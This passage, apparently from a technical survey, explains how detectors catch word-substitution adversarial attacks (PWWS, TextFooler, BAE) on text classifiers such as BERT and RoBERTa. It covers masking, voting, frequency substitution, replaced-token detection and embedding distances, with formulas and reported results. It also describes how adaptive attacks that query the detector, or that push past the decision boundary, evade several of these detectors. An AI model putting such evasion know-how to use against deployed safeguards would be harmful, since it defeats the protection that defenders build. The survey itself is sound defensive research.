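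The gradient ranking picks out non-keywords fairly well. On average, 86% of the words it discarded were also non-keywords by the $\gamma = 1$ test, compared with about 70% for a random choice. GradMLMD's F1 was at most 0.5% lower than MLMD's in 43 of the 48 combinations. In one of the other five, PWWS against an LSTM (an older type of network) on AG News, it was 1.1% lower.

### What refilling adds

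The choice of masked language model makes a modest difference. Zhang and colleagues compared BERT, ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and RoBERTa on sentences attacked with TextFooler. RoBERTa did best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of dataset and victim model, but in ten of them its accuracy was at most 2.2 percentage points above BERT's. Its largest gain over BERT was on SST-2 with BERT as the victim model, where accuracy rose from 83.9% to 90.1%, but the 2025 paper reports only 87.4% for MLMD with RoBERTa in the same setting.

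Zhang and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's advantage to its larger and more varied training data, which they say helps it approximate ordinary text better. Training RoBERTa further on news items and film reviews raised MLMD's accuracy by about one more point on average. Another possible explanation for both results is that a better masked language model simply guesses the original words of clean sentences more often.

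Removing the refill step has a larger effect, especially when the detector masks only some of the words. The table shows accuracy on AG News before and after removing the step, with BERT as the victim model.

| Attack | MLMD | GradMLMD |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 95.9% → 93.1% | 95.9% → 90.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.3% → 96.1% | 97.9% → 94.7% |
| TextBugger | 95.0% → 92.5% | 95.1% → 90.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 93.8% → 89.3% | 94.0% → 87.8% |

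The average loss is 3.0 points for MLMD and 5.0 for GradMLMD. Little of this seems to come from the number of samples, although each word has three refilled versions and only one masked version. In a separate test, the F1 score fell only slightly when Zhang and colleagues refilled each gap once. It also fell when they used more than three candidates, probably because the less likely candidates fit the sentence badly and disturb clean text as well.

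Refilling also improved GRADMASK, a detector with a different score. It masks several important words at once and measures the change in confidence. When the victim model was a convolutional network (CNN), an older design that reads short runs of words, refilling raised GRADMASK's accuracy against DeepWordBug on AG News from 77.0% to 85.6%. This makes it more likely that the fitting words themselves help, and not just some feature of MLMD's formula.

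### Replacing most of the sentence at once

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, avoid the problem of partly clean samples by changing many words at once. They argue that the attacker's replacements work together because the attack chose each one with the others in place, so random changes across the sentence should break their combined effect.

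The first test used 1,000 AG News items that a CNN had classified correctly. With 40% of the words replaced by an "unknown" marker, the CNN still classified over 90% of the clean items correctly, and half of the items attacked with TextFooler regained their correct label. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than the marker on both groups, because it removes the attacker's words but keeps more of the meaning.

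The resulting detector, Randomized Substitution and Vote, makes 25 copies of the input. In each copy, it replaces a random 60% of the words with synonyms (80% for long IMDB reviews), taken from WordNet and from a list of words with similar embeddings. It never replaces the most frequent words, such as "the". The victim model then returns logits for each copy, which are the raw outputs that it normally converts into confidences. If $\ell(x_i)_y$ is the logit of label $y$ for copy $x_i$, the voted label is

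$$z_{\text{vote}}(x) = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{25} \ell(x_i)_y$$

The detector flags the input if the voted label differs from the original label $z(x)$. The same rule can be written as a score with a cut-off of zero:

$$s(x) = \max_y \sum_{i=1}^{25} \ell(x_i)_y - \sum_{i=1}^{25} \ell(x_i)_{z(x)}$$

The score is zero if the original label wins the vote and positive if another label wins. The defender does not need to fit a cut-off, but the published rule offers no way to set the false-positive rate in advance.

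Because the detector adds up logits, a few confident predictions can outweigh many uncertain ones. Suppose the victim model labels a review negative, and gives three copies logits of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for "negative" and 0.4, 0.4 and 3.0 for "positive". Two of the three copies keep the label, but the totals are 1.7 for "negative" and 3.8 for "positive", so the detector flags a review that a plain count of labels would have accepted.

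The copies are much less likely than MLMD's samples to preserve the whole attack. If an attacker changed three words of a 20-word sentence and the detector replaces 12 at random, only about 5% of the copies keep all three changes, compared with 85% of MLMD's samples. But the copies often read badly. In one attacked news item about a browser flaw, "puts" became "blue", giving "flaw that blue users at risk". The victim model had labelled the attacked item world news with 54.2% confidence, and the vote changed the label back to science and technology with 93.6% confidence. None of the copies shown restored the original wording, so the method relies on the victim model classifying text correctly despite clumsy synonyms.

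Wang and colleagues tested the detector against five synonym attacks, including PWWS and TextFooler. Its F1 scores ranged from 86.7% to 97.4% across three datasets and three victim models. They use "detection accuracy" to mean the victim model's accuracy when the voted label replaces the original one, not the share of attacks caught. On IMDB, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 9.5%, and voting restored it to 89.1%.

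On clean text, voting changed accuracy by no more than about one point in most settings, but the false-positive rate can't be calculated from that change. If the victim model misclassifies a clean sentence and the vote produces a different wrong label, the detector flags the sentence but accuracy stays the same. This could happen often on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics, where the victim models misclassified 23–31% of the clean test items.

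Tests with different settings support the defaults. For the CNN on AG News, recovery from TextFooler improved as the detector replaced more words, up to 60%, while accuracy on clean items fell only slightly. Results stabilized at about ten copies. Protecting more than the most frequent 2% of words from replacement made detection much worse, because too many of the attacker's words then remained in every copy.

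Wang and colleagues also ran attacks that could query the detector while searching for replacements. The CNN with voting still classified 81.4 to 89.4% of the resulting AG News items correctly. With the frequency-based method of Mozes and colleagues, accuracy was 42.7 to 50.9%, probably because an attacker can avoid that method by choosing common words. The random copies make it harder for an attacker to tell whether a replacement has helped. An attacker could remove much of this noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers, but the attack would require more queries.

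### Giving each word its own vote

*VoteTRANS* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2023) goes back to changing one word at a time, but it looks for a single word whose replacement usually changes the label, instead of averaging over the whole sentence. *CheckHARD* (Nguyen-Son, Ung and colleagues) had already used label changes after single-word replacements to detect attacks, correct the label and suggest which words the attacker had altered.

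VoteTRANS borrows its replacements from an existing attack, called the auxiliary attack. With PWWS, for example, it tries the WordNet synonyms that PWWS would try, and discards those that fail the attack's own checks. It starts with the words that the auxiliary attack ranks as most important. The victim model labels each version, and the defender can add support models, which are other classifiers trained for the same task. If $T_i$ is the set of versions that replace word $i$, and $G$ contains the victim model and any support models, label $y$ receives

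$$V_i(y) = \sum_{x' \in T_i} \sum_{g \in G} \mathbb{1}\big[z_g(x') = y\big]$$

votes, where $z_g(x')$ is the label that model $g$ predicts. The detector flags the sentence if, for any word $i$,

$$\max_{y \neq z(x)} V_i(y) \geq V_i(z(x))$$

A tie is enough to meet this condition, and the detector stops as soon as one word meets it. It accepts a sentence only after checking every word, so clean sentences usually take longer to check than attacked ones.

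In an item about a project to test wireless public transport, PWWS replaced "test" with "tryout" and "wireless" with "radiocommunication", which changed a CNN's label for it from science and technology to business. When VoteTRANS replaces "radiocommunication" with "radio" or "wireless", the CNN predicts science and technology again. Those votes are enough to flag the item, whatever the CNN predicts when VoteTRANS replaces the other words.

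With no support models and only two possible labels, VoteTRANS is equivalent to scoring a text by the highest share of changed labels for any one word, with a cut-off of 0.5. MLMD takes the average across words instead. In the earlier example, the clean sentence changed label in three of 60 samples. If all three belonged to the same word, MLMD would still give the sentence a safe score of 0.95, but VoteTRANS's rule applied to the same samples would flag it.

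Checking more words gives more chances for a false alarm. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues checked all the words in IMDB reviews instead of the most important 10%, the true-positive rate rose from 97.6% to 98.8%, but the F1 score fell from 96.6% to 95.4% because the detector flagged more clean reviews.

### The support model as a second opinion

Most of the reported results use RoBERTa as a support model, which makes the rule easier to trigger. RoBERTa and the victim model each get one vote on every replacement. If the victim model keeps the attacker's label on every version and RoBERTa always gives the correct one, the vote is a tie. VoteTRANS then flags the sentence because the two classifiers disagree, even though the victim model's label never changed.

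VoteTRANS did not need the support model to catch most PWWS attacks on the CNN with AG News items. Without support, it caught 237 of 250 attacked items, a true-positive rate of 94.8%, and raised 11 false alarms on 250 clean items, for an F1 score of 95.2%. With RoBERTa as support, it caught 248 attacks (99.2%) and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 96.5%.

The support model helped more when the replacements were a poor match for the attack. When VoteTRANS used TextFooler's replacements to detect PWWS, adding RoBERTa as the support model raised the F1 score from 91.1% to 96.5%. With replacements from Checklist, a method that mainly swaps names, places and numbers, the score rose from 41.4% to 83.9%. Such swaps rarely undo a synonym attack, so most of that improvement probably comes from RoBERTa labelling the sentence differently from the target model. Comparing just the two models'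 labels on the input would be a useful baseline.

Replacements can also be too disruptive. In a test on AG News with an attack that inserts typing errors, VoteTRANS made its replacements by inserting the same kind of errors. With RoBERTa as support, it caught 98.0% of attacks, but its F1 score was only 80.3%. If half of the test items were clean, as in the main tests, it must have wrongly flagged nearly half of the clean items.

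### Short sentences and fragile originals

VoteTRANS can run without information about which attack produced a sentence, but that information improves detection on short text. The table shows F1 scores for detecting attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with RoBERTa as the support model. The first column of scores uses replacements from the attack itself, and the second uses replacements from PWWS. The Rotten Tomatoes texts are film-review sentences of about 19 words.

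| Dataset and attack | Same attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| IMDB, BAE | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| AG News, BAE | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 79.1% | 65.5% |

Many of BAE's replacements are not synonyms, so replacing them with WordNet synonyms from PWWS may not restore the original meaning. A short sentence also has few other words that could reveal the attack.

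Continuing the attack past the boundary also weakens VoteTRANS. Nguyen-Son and colleagues made PWWS continue until the CNN's confidence in the wrong label reached 90% on AG News, and the detector's F1 score fell to 79.2%. Only 19 attacked items reached that level, so the figure is imprecise. In a separate test, they included the detector in PWWS's search. The attack's success rate fell from 88.8% without a detector to 0.4% on AG News, and from 100% to 4.3% on IMDB. To escape detection, an attack must find a sentence whose label survives the vote on every word, and the standard PWWS search rarely finds one.

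Some attacks go undetected because the original sentence's label was easier to change than the attacked version's. Nguyen-Son and colleagues traced 40.7% of the attacks that VoteTRANS missed on Rotten Tomatoes to such originals. DistilBERT correctly labelled the clean sentence "your children will be occupied for 72 minute" as negative, but 29 of 39 single-word replacements changed the label to positive. The PWWS attack changed it by replacing "children" with "child" and "minute" with "minutes". Only one of 42 replacements then changed the attacked version's label, so a count of surviving labels would have rated the clean sentence as more suspicious. Nguyen-Son and colleagues found originals this fragile in 4.4% of the Rotten Tomatoes test sentences and 1.2% of the IMDB reviews.

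## Scores that measure the change in confidence after an edit

A defender who can see the victim model's confidence can use the size of its change after an edit as the detection score, often with only one edited copy of the sentence. Counting labels misses any change in confidence that leaves the label the same. If masking a word cuts the confidence from 99% to 51%, for example, the label count is the same as if the confidence had not moved.

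### Feature squeezing in image classifiers

The idea comes from work on images. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, gave a classifier both an image and a simplified copy of it, and measured the difference between the two outputs. One way to simplify, or "squeeze", an image is to reduce its number of colour levels. Another is to replace each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Both remove fine detail that a person hardly notices but that many attacks depend on. If $x_{sq}$ is the squeezed copy, the score is the L1 distance between the two confidence vectors:

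$$s(x) = \sum_y \big| f(x)_y - f(x_{sq})_y \big|$$

Suppose that squeezing a picture lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.90 to 0.20, raises "dog" from 0.05 to 0.75 and leaves "horse" at 0.05. The score is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.70 + 0.70 + 0 = 1.40. Any probability that one label loses is gained by others, so the sum counts it twice and can range from 0 to 2. With two labels, the score is exactly twice the change in the predicted label's confidence, but with more labels it can be larger because it also includes probability that moves between the other labels.

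The squeezer has to disturb the attack without disturbing clean images. On small colour photographs, Xu and colleagues tried reducing each colour channel to two levels. This damaged clean photographs so badly that the cut-off had to be 1.9997, almost the maximum, and the detector caught only 1.3% of successful attacks. A two-by-two-pixel median filter caught 83.6%. On handwritten digits, which are already nearly black and white, reducing the image to two levels caught 90.3%.

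Because a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, Xu and colleagues also combined several squeezers and used the highest of their scores. This raised detection to 98.2% on digits but only to 84.5% on photographs. They note that taking the highest score may increase false positives, since it always selects the squeezer that does the most damage to a clean image.

A weak classifier also causes false alarms. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, tested one median filter against a family of strong image attacks. On digits, a cut-off of 0.1147 gave a true-positive rate of 99.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%. On photographs, the best cut-off was 0.7423, and the false-positive rate was 20.3%. They attribute the higher false-positive rate to the photograph classifier, which was only 78.3% accurate and gave unstable outputs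 for many clean images.

### Replacing rare words with common ones

Text detectors need a way to simplify the input other than reducing colour levels. Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions (FGWS), the method of Mozes and colleagues that restored the comedy sentence, replaces rare words. Mozes and colleagues first compared how often words occur in the victim model's training text, using the natural logarithm of the count. In IMDB reviews, the words that PWWS removed averaged 6.9 on this scale and their substitutes averaged 4.4, so a typical substitute was about 12 times rarer. On SST-2 the averages were 4.8 and 2.9, a factor of about seven.

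Random synonyms produced an even larger gap on IMDB, from 7.6 to 3.4. The rarity therefore comes mainly from using synonym lists, not from the attacker's search for damaging words.

FGWS considers every word whose log frequency is below a limit $\delta$. It collects the word's WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings, picks the most frequent candidate, and makes the replacement if that candidate is more common than the original word. It makes all the replacements in one copy, $x'$, and computes

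$$s(x) = f(x)_{z(x)} - f(x')_{z(x)}$$

A positive score means that the replacements lowered the model's confidence in its first label. If they raised it, the score is negative and FGWS accepts the sentence.

FGWS detected 76.4% of PWWS attacks on RoBERTa on IMDB, with a false-positive rate of 9.3%, and 65.6% on SST-2, with a false-positive rate of 11.4%. Choosing replacements by frequency improves detection a good deal. Mozes and colleagues tried a simpler detector that replaced only words missing from the training vocabulary, with randomly chosen related words. For a CNN attacked with PWWS on IMDB, this detector had an F1 score of 45.4%, compared with 83.9% for FGWS. Replacement did little harm to accuracy on clean text, which fell by 0.2 points for RoBERTa on IMDB and by 1.8 points on SST-2.

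The method still uses some attack data, because Mozes and colleagues chose $\delta$ using attacked sentences. It also depends on the attacker using rare words. When the researchers limited attacks to substitutes as common as the original words, the attacks became much weaker because few candidates were left. But an attacker can still use the attacks that succeed, and FGWS has little basis for detecting them.

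### Masking the words with the largest gradients

Moon, Joty and Chi (2022), in *GradMask*, replaced the frequency rule with the victim model's own gradients. Their detector ranks words by the gradient norm that GradMLMD later used. It masks the top $K$ words together, which gives a copy $x^m$, and squares the change in confidence:

$$s(x) = \big(f(x)_{z(x)} - f(x^m)_{z(x)}\big)^2$$

In one example, an attack changed "compelling" to "compel" in a sentence about a documentary. GradMask masked "compel" but also "documentary", which the attack had not changed.

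Moon and colleagues assume that losing even a few of the attacker's words undoes much of the attack, while losing a few words from a clean sentence has little effect because the remaining words make up for them.

The table shows AUC for attacks on RoBERTa, with three words masked by GradMask.

| Dataset and attack | FGWS | GradMask |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 90.9% | 95.4% |
| AG News, PWWS | 94.7% | 95.7% |
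| IMDB, BAE | 66.6% | 95.2% |
| AG News, BAE | 62.6% | 83.8% |
| SST-2, BAE | 60.1% | 79.4% |

GradMask and FGWS perform similarly against PWWS, which substitutes rare words. Against BAE, which substitutes more common words, FGWS performs close to chance. Moon and colleagues also restricted an attack to frequent words and still found successful adversarial examples. GradMask performs worst on the short sentences of SST-2, where three masks remove much of the meaning.

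### RTD-Guard looks for words that seem replaced

RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, uses a separate model to find words that look out of place. It does not use gradients, so it needs no access to the victim model's internals.

That model is half of ELECTRA, a language model trained with a task called replaced token detection. During training, a generator fills in the roughly 15% of a text's tokens that are hidden from it. A discriminator then classifies every token in the completed text as original or replaced. For example, the generator might turn "the waiter brought the bill" into "the waiter brought the soup", and the discriminator should pick out "soup". If the generator produces "bill", the token counts as original.

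An attacker does something similar to a sentence, exchanging a few words for plausible substitutes. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the discriminator as it is, without training it on attacked text. RTD-Guard works in four steps:

1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The victim model classifies the input and the masked copy.
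4. The detector computes the same squared change in confidence as GradMask, and flags the input if the result is above 0.09.

A cut-off of 0.09 corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3. The detector needs only two queries to the victim model.

One example is a news item about the Dutch cyclist Leontien Zijlaard-van Moorsel winning an Olympic time trial. The victim model classified the original as "Sports" with 0.99 confidence. The attack changed 11 words, turning "time trial" into "time experiments" and "Olympic Centre" into "Olimpia Clinics", and the model classified the result as "Sci/Tech" with 0.63 confidence. All five masks covered altered words, and the model classified the masked text as "Sports" again, with 0.98 confidence.

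The score uses the confidence in "Sci/Tech", the label of the incoming text. After masking, the other three labels together can have at most 0.02, so the confidence in "Sci/Tech" fell by at least 0.61:

$$s(x) \geq (0.63 - 0.02)^2 = 0.3721$$

This is about four times the cut-off, even though six of the attacker's changes, including "decorating" for "medal", were still in the masked copy.

The discriminator also flags tokens that the attacker did not change. In an item about a Russian orphan, it correctly flagged parts of "enact" and "Clockwork", which had replaced "adopts" and "Victoria". It also flagged the punctuation around "#39", a badly converted apostrophe in the original text. Masking such characters does not harm a clean item. In an item about e-mail fraud, however, one mask covered "chief" in the unaltered headline "E-mail scam targets police chief". The label still returned from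 "World" to "Sci/Tech", with a confidence of 0.96.

### Changing the edit and the discriminator

Zhu and colleagues tested whether masking is the best way to neutralise the five tokens. The table shows TPR10 on AG News. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter checks on grammar and meaning.

| What happens to the tokens | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
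| "Unknown" marker | 97.8% | 96.8% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Delete | 97.6% | 96.2% | 97.1% | 96.3% |
| Refill | 97.5% | 97.4% | 95.2% | 100% |

The differences are small, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that finding the attacker's words matters more than what the detector does with them. Filling the gaps with fitting words did not help RTD-Guard, although it had improved MLMD by about three points on the same dataset. This may be because MLMD edits every word, including those that carry the meaning of a clean sentence, so a fitting replacement limits the damage. RTD-Guard edits mostly odd words, and losing those does less damage.

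The size of the discriminator matters mainly for replacements that fit the context. On AG News attacked with BAE, TPR10 was 90.9% with a discriminator of 14 million parameters, 97.1% with 110 million and 98.1% with 335 million. On IMDB, however, the 110-million-parameter model had a higher TPR10 than the largest against both BAE (98.6% and 98.0%) and TF-adj (97.4% and 96.3%). These results conflict with Zhu and colleagues' description of the improvement as progressive across all attacks and datasets.

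A discriminator also works only for the language it learned, so RTD-Guard needs a suitable one for each language it has to protect.

### Why more masks hurt GradMask

An attack often changes several words, so masking more of them should help. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of masks, RTD-Guard's F1 score stayed level or rose, but GradMask's fell noticeably, mainly because it began to flag clean sentences.

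They explain this by what each ranking measures. A gradient measures how much a word matters to the current prediction. The words that matter most in an attacked sentence are often the attacker's, while in a clean sentence they are the words that carry the meaning. In the clean comedy sentence from SST-2, "smart", "sweet" and "playful" would probably rank highest. Without them, little in the sentence indicates a positive review, so the victim model's confidence drops and the detector raises a false alarm.

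The discriminator ranks words by how badly they fit their context. In a clean sentence, the worst-fitting words are usually names, rare terms or connecting words, and the model can often classify the text without them. Masking more words therefore removes more of an attack but little of a clean sentence's meaning.

This account fits Tuck and Verma's finding that gradients locate most of the attacker's words; GradMask's difficulty is with clean text. The account also explains why Zhu and colleagues got their best results from GradMask with only one mask, or two against TF-adj. But it holds only if the odd words of a clean sentence are dispensable, which is less likely in a short sentence. Most of the texts they tested were much longer than the comedy sentence, which has seven words and would keep only two after five masks, whichever model was used to place them.

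### What squaring does to the score

Moon and colleagues square the change in confidence to give large changes more weight. Squaring removes the sign of the change, but it has no other effect on the decision when each sentence has one change and the cut-off is fixed. A squared change exceeds 0.09 exactly when the change itself exceeds 0.3 in either direction. Squaring also preserves the ranking of sentences by size of change, so AUC and TPR10 stay the same.

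The table compares the scores when the victim model has two labels. The cut-offs in the bottom row all correspond to a change in confidence of 0.3.

| Confidence in the original label | Drop (as in FGWS) | L1 distance | Squared change | Label flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.1225 | No |
| 0.60 → 0.95 | −0.35 | 0.70 | 0.1225 | No |
| 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | Yes |
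| Cut-off | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.09 | |

Suppose a clean review starts at a confidence of 0.60 because it contains an unusual name, and masking the name raises the confidence to 0.95. RTD-Guard flags the review even though the model is now more confident in the label, because the squared change, 0.1225, is above the cut-off of 0.09. FGWS would accept the review. This kind of false alarm can only happen when the initial confidence is below 0.70, because the confidence must rise by more than 0.3 and cannot exceed 1. Counting only drops would prevent it and would probably miss few attacks, because removing an attacker's words should lower the confidence in the attacker's label.

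The last case is a missed label flip. Masking lowers the sentence's confidence from 0.55 to 0.30, so the prediction changes to the other label, which now has a confidence of 0.70. A label count would include this flip, but the squared change of 0.0625 is below the cut-off. Attacks that stop just past the decision boundary often leave starting confidences in this range. The attacked comedy sentence was 56.3% negative, so RTD-Guard would flag it only if that confidence fell below 26.3%.

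The limit can be even stricter when there are many labels. A classifier with ten topics may choose one with a confidence of only 0.28. No edit can lower that by 0.3, so the detector could flag the sentence only if the confidence rose.

### A separate reading for every word

RTD-Guard makes one copy and needs to mask the right words in it. A detector can avoid this choice by editing each word in turn and recording what happens. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, call their reading the Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR). If $x^{(i)}$ is the sentence with an "unknown" marker in place of word $i$, and $\ell$ gives the victim model's logits, then

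$$\text{WDR}_i = \ell(x^{(i)})_{z(x)} - \max_{y \neq z(x)} \ell(x^{(i)})_y$$

This score is the original label's logit minus the highest other logit, measured after the edit. It is negative if the edit changes the label. Confidence levels off near 100% but logits do not, so the score can show a change that would be hard to see in the confidence.

In one example, an attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a scathing film review, and the victim model labelled the edited review positive.

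| Word replaced by the marker | Original review | Attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Removing either of the attacker's words brings back the negative label. The original review keeps a wide margin even when "worst" is removed. Removing "absolutely", which the attacker did not change, cuts the attacked review's margin from 4.02 to 0.79 but lowers the original's by only 0.03. As with MLMD and in Tuck and Verma's experiments, the attack has made the whole text unstable.

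Mosca and colleagues use a classifier, rather than a formula, to reduce the readings to one number. They sort the readings, pad the list with zeros to a fixed length, and give it to a classifier made of 29 small decision trees, which returns a probability that the text is adversarial. The detector uses this probability as its score and compares it with a cut-off. An analysis of the trees showed that the first three readings in the sorted list had the most influence, which fits attacks that need only two or three decisive words.

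Training the trees requires attacked text (3,000 texts for the IMDB version, half of them attacked), but the trained trees transfer fairly well. Trees trained only on PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews scored an F1 of 92.1% on that attack, 94.2% on TextFooler and 88.0% on BAE. On the short sentences of Rotten Tomatoes, F1 fell to 74.1% for PWWS, although the true-positive rate was still 85.1%. These figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged more than a third of the clean sentences. Mosca and colleagues explain that the classifier's prediction may depend on a few words as strongly for a short clean sentence as for an attacked one. The method also needs one query per word, which makes it slow on long texts.

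### Measuring how the importance spreads

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextDefense*, do reduce the readings to a single score by formula. They delete each word and record the fall in confidence, $s_i$, which is TextFooler's measure of importance applied to the predicted label. In clean text, they found, either no word matters much or a few relevant words matter a lot. In attacked text, many words matter somewhat, including irrelevant ones. To measure this spread they use

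$$H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i| \log |s_i|$$

and flag texts with a high value. They call it entropy, although the $|s_i|$ do not add up to 1 as the probabilities in a true entropy would. The formula adds up all the words, so longer texts should score higher. But Shen and colleagues report that a random sample of words gives nearly the same value as the full text, which suggests that their program divides by the number of words.

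In an invented example that uses that division and natural logarithms, two 20-word texts each have importance values that add up to 0.32. In the clean text, one word has an importance of 0.301 and the other 19 have 0.001 each, so the score is 0.025. In the attacked text, every word has an importance of 0.016, so the score is 0.066. With a cut-off of 0.05, which is within the range of 0.04 to 0.06 that worked best in their tests, the detector flags only the attacked text.

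A word's contribution to the score peaks at an importance of about 0.37 and then falls. A word whose deletion lowers the confidence by 0.99 contributes only 0.01 before the division. This protects clean texts that depend on a single keyword, but it also means that the score does not simply measure how much the confidence changes.

Shen and colleagues compared nine ways of summarising the readings. The table shows AUC for five of them.

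| Summary of the importance values | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 0.889 | 0.927 | 0.929 |
| Standard deviation | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| Quartile deviation | 0.965 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| Entropy | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.975 |

The quartile deviation is the gap between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. It does almost as well as the entropy, so the logarithm is not essential. It also ignores how extreme the values in the top and bottom quarters are. The attacker's words would usually be in those quarters, so most of the signal must come from ordinary words whose importance has shifted. This may be why random sampling works. Ten random words from an Amazon review gave nearly the same AUC as all of them.

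Shen and colleagues also tried the formula with gradient norms in place of the fall in confidence. The AUC was between 0.12 and 0.26, and they concluded that gradients cannot capture a word's importance. But an AUC of 0.12 is far from chance, and reversing the score would raise it to 0.88. The formula may have caused the low AUC, because gradient norms can exceed 1, where $-s \log s$ is negative and keeps falling as $s$ grows. The text with the largest gradients would then get the lowest scores.

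Continuing the attack past the decision boundary also weakens this score. When Shen and colleagues made TextFooler push the confidence in the true label below 0.20, AUC was 0.930. When they lowered the threshold to 0.02, AUC fell to 0.662, and the attack still succeeded on 76% of texts. However, the share of altered words rose from 13% to 23%, and the share of results that passed an automatic check for acceptable English fell from 42% to 22%.

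LBD-UAA, a detector from 2024, also starts with one reading per token, in this case a loss value $L_i$. Its score is the gap between the extremes:

$$s(x) = \max_i L_i - \min_i L_i$$

If most tokens in a text have values near 0.2 and one has 3.1, the gap is about 2.9 and the text looks suspicious. A single unusual token is enough to raise the score, which helps when an attack relies on one or two words but may also cause the detector to flag clean text with one odd word. The results for the range in TextDefense suggest that the middle values contain useful information that such a score leaves out, although TextDefense measured changes in confidence, not losses.

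### Comparing two classifiers on the same sentence

A defender can also leave the sentence alone and change the model. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, give the input to two classifiers trained for the same task, $f_1$ and $f_2$. The detector flags the text if the two labels differ. If they agree, it computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two confidence vectors, and flags the text if the result reaches a cut-off:

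$$D(x) = \sum_y f_1(x)_y \ln \frac{f_1(x)_y}{f_2(x)_y}$$

The divergence is zero if the two classifiers give identical confidences. Comparing labels alone is not enough, because an attack on one classifier often fools the other. Among TextBugger attacks on a CNN, 54.6% also fooled an LSTM on Rotten Tomatoes and 31.3% on IMDB.

In one example, an attack that translates a sentence into another language and back turned "an appealingly juvenile trifle" into "a delightful childish trifle". Both classifiers wrongly called the review negative, the CNN with a confidence of 0.966 and the LSTM with 0.681. The divergence is

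$$0.966 \ln \frac{0.966}{0.681} + 0.034 \ln \frac{0.034}{0.319} \approx 0.261$$

The cut-off was 0.111, so the detector flagged the sentence. The divergence depends on the order of the classifiers, and the same confidences give about 0.47 with the LSTM first. A defender therefore has to keep the order fixed and choose the cut-off for that order.

Adding the divergence to the label comparison raised the average detection rate from 60% to 82% for attacks on the CNN and from 65% to 83% for attacks on the LSTM. The two lower rates give a rough idea of how many attacks a detector such as VoteTRANS might catch from disagreement alone, although the CNN and LSTM are smaller and older classifiers than RoBERTa.

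False alarms also rose. Dong and colleagues report that clean texts made up 26% of flagged texts in the CNN tests and 21% in the LSTM tests, up from 12% and 8%. They call this the false-positive rate, although it is a share of flagged texts rather than clean texts. With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, it would mean that roughly 29% and 22% of clean texts were flagged. Rotten Tomatoes was the worst dataset. Both classifiers were less than 80% accurate on it, so they could be expected to disagree about some ordinary sentences.

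An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool both classifiers in a similar way. Dong and colleagues modified TextBugger to search for texts that do this. On news items, its success rate was 64.3% against a single classifier with no detector, 1.7% against two classifiers and 0.2% against three. It succeeded more often on Rotten Tomatoes, at 25.7% against two classifiers and 12.4% against three.

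## Scores taken from inside the model or from clean training sentences

A detector can also check where the victim model places a sentence among the clean sentences it was trained on, without changing the sentence or the model. Most of these detectors use the embedding the model computes just before it chooses a label, which has 768 numbers in the standard versions of BERT and RoBERTa. A few instead change the model's internal values slightly and observe how the output changes.

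### Distance from a class of clean sentences

Let $h(x)$ be the embedding of sentence $x$. For each class $c$, the detector computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the training embeddings and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the class is

$$D^2(x) = (h(x) - \mu_c)^T \, \Sigma_c^{-1} \, (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

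This measures distance relative to the spread of the class. In an invented example with only two numbers per embedding, the mean is (0, 0), the variance is 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. A sentence at (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1, and one at (0, 2) has 2²/0.25 = 16. Both are two units from the mean, but clean sentences often stray that far in the first direction and hardly ever in the second. A cut-off of 9 would flag only the second sentence. (Colombo and colleagues print the formula without inverting $\Sigma$, which would swap the two results, so this is presumably a misprint.)

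The method comes from work on images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes the image version, which scores an input by its distance to the nearest class. Yoo and colleagues instead use the distance to the class the victim model predicts. The two scores can differ near the decision boundary, where a sentence the model labels negative may still lie closer to the positive reviews.

### Robust Density Estimation

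A covariance matrix for 768 numbers has about 295,000 distinct entries, and many directions in the embedding are nearly redundant. Yoo and colleagues found variances as small as $10^{-12}$. If the estimated mean is wrong by 0.001 in a direction with that variance, the error adds $0.001^2 / 10^{-12}$, or one million, to the squared distance. Outliers among the training sentences also distort the estimates.

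Their detector, Robust Density Estimation (RDE), deals with both problems:

1. It computes the embeddings of 8,000 training sentences.
2. It reduces each embedding to 100 numbers with kernel PCA, which keeps the patterns, including curved ones, that account for most of the variation.
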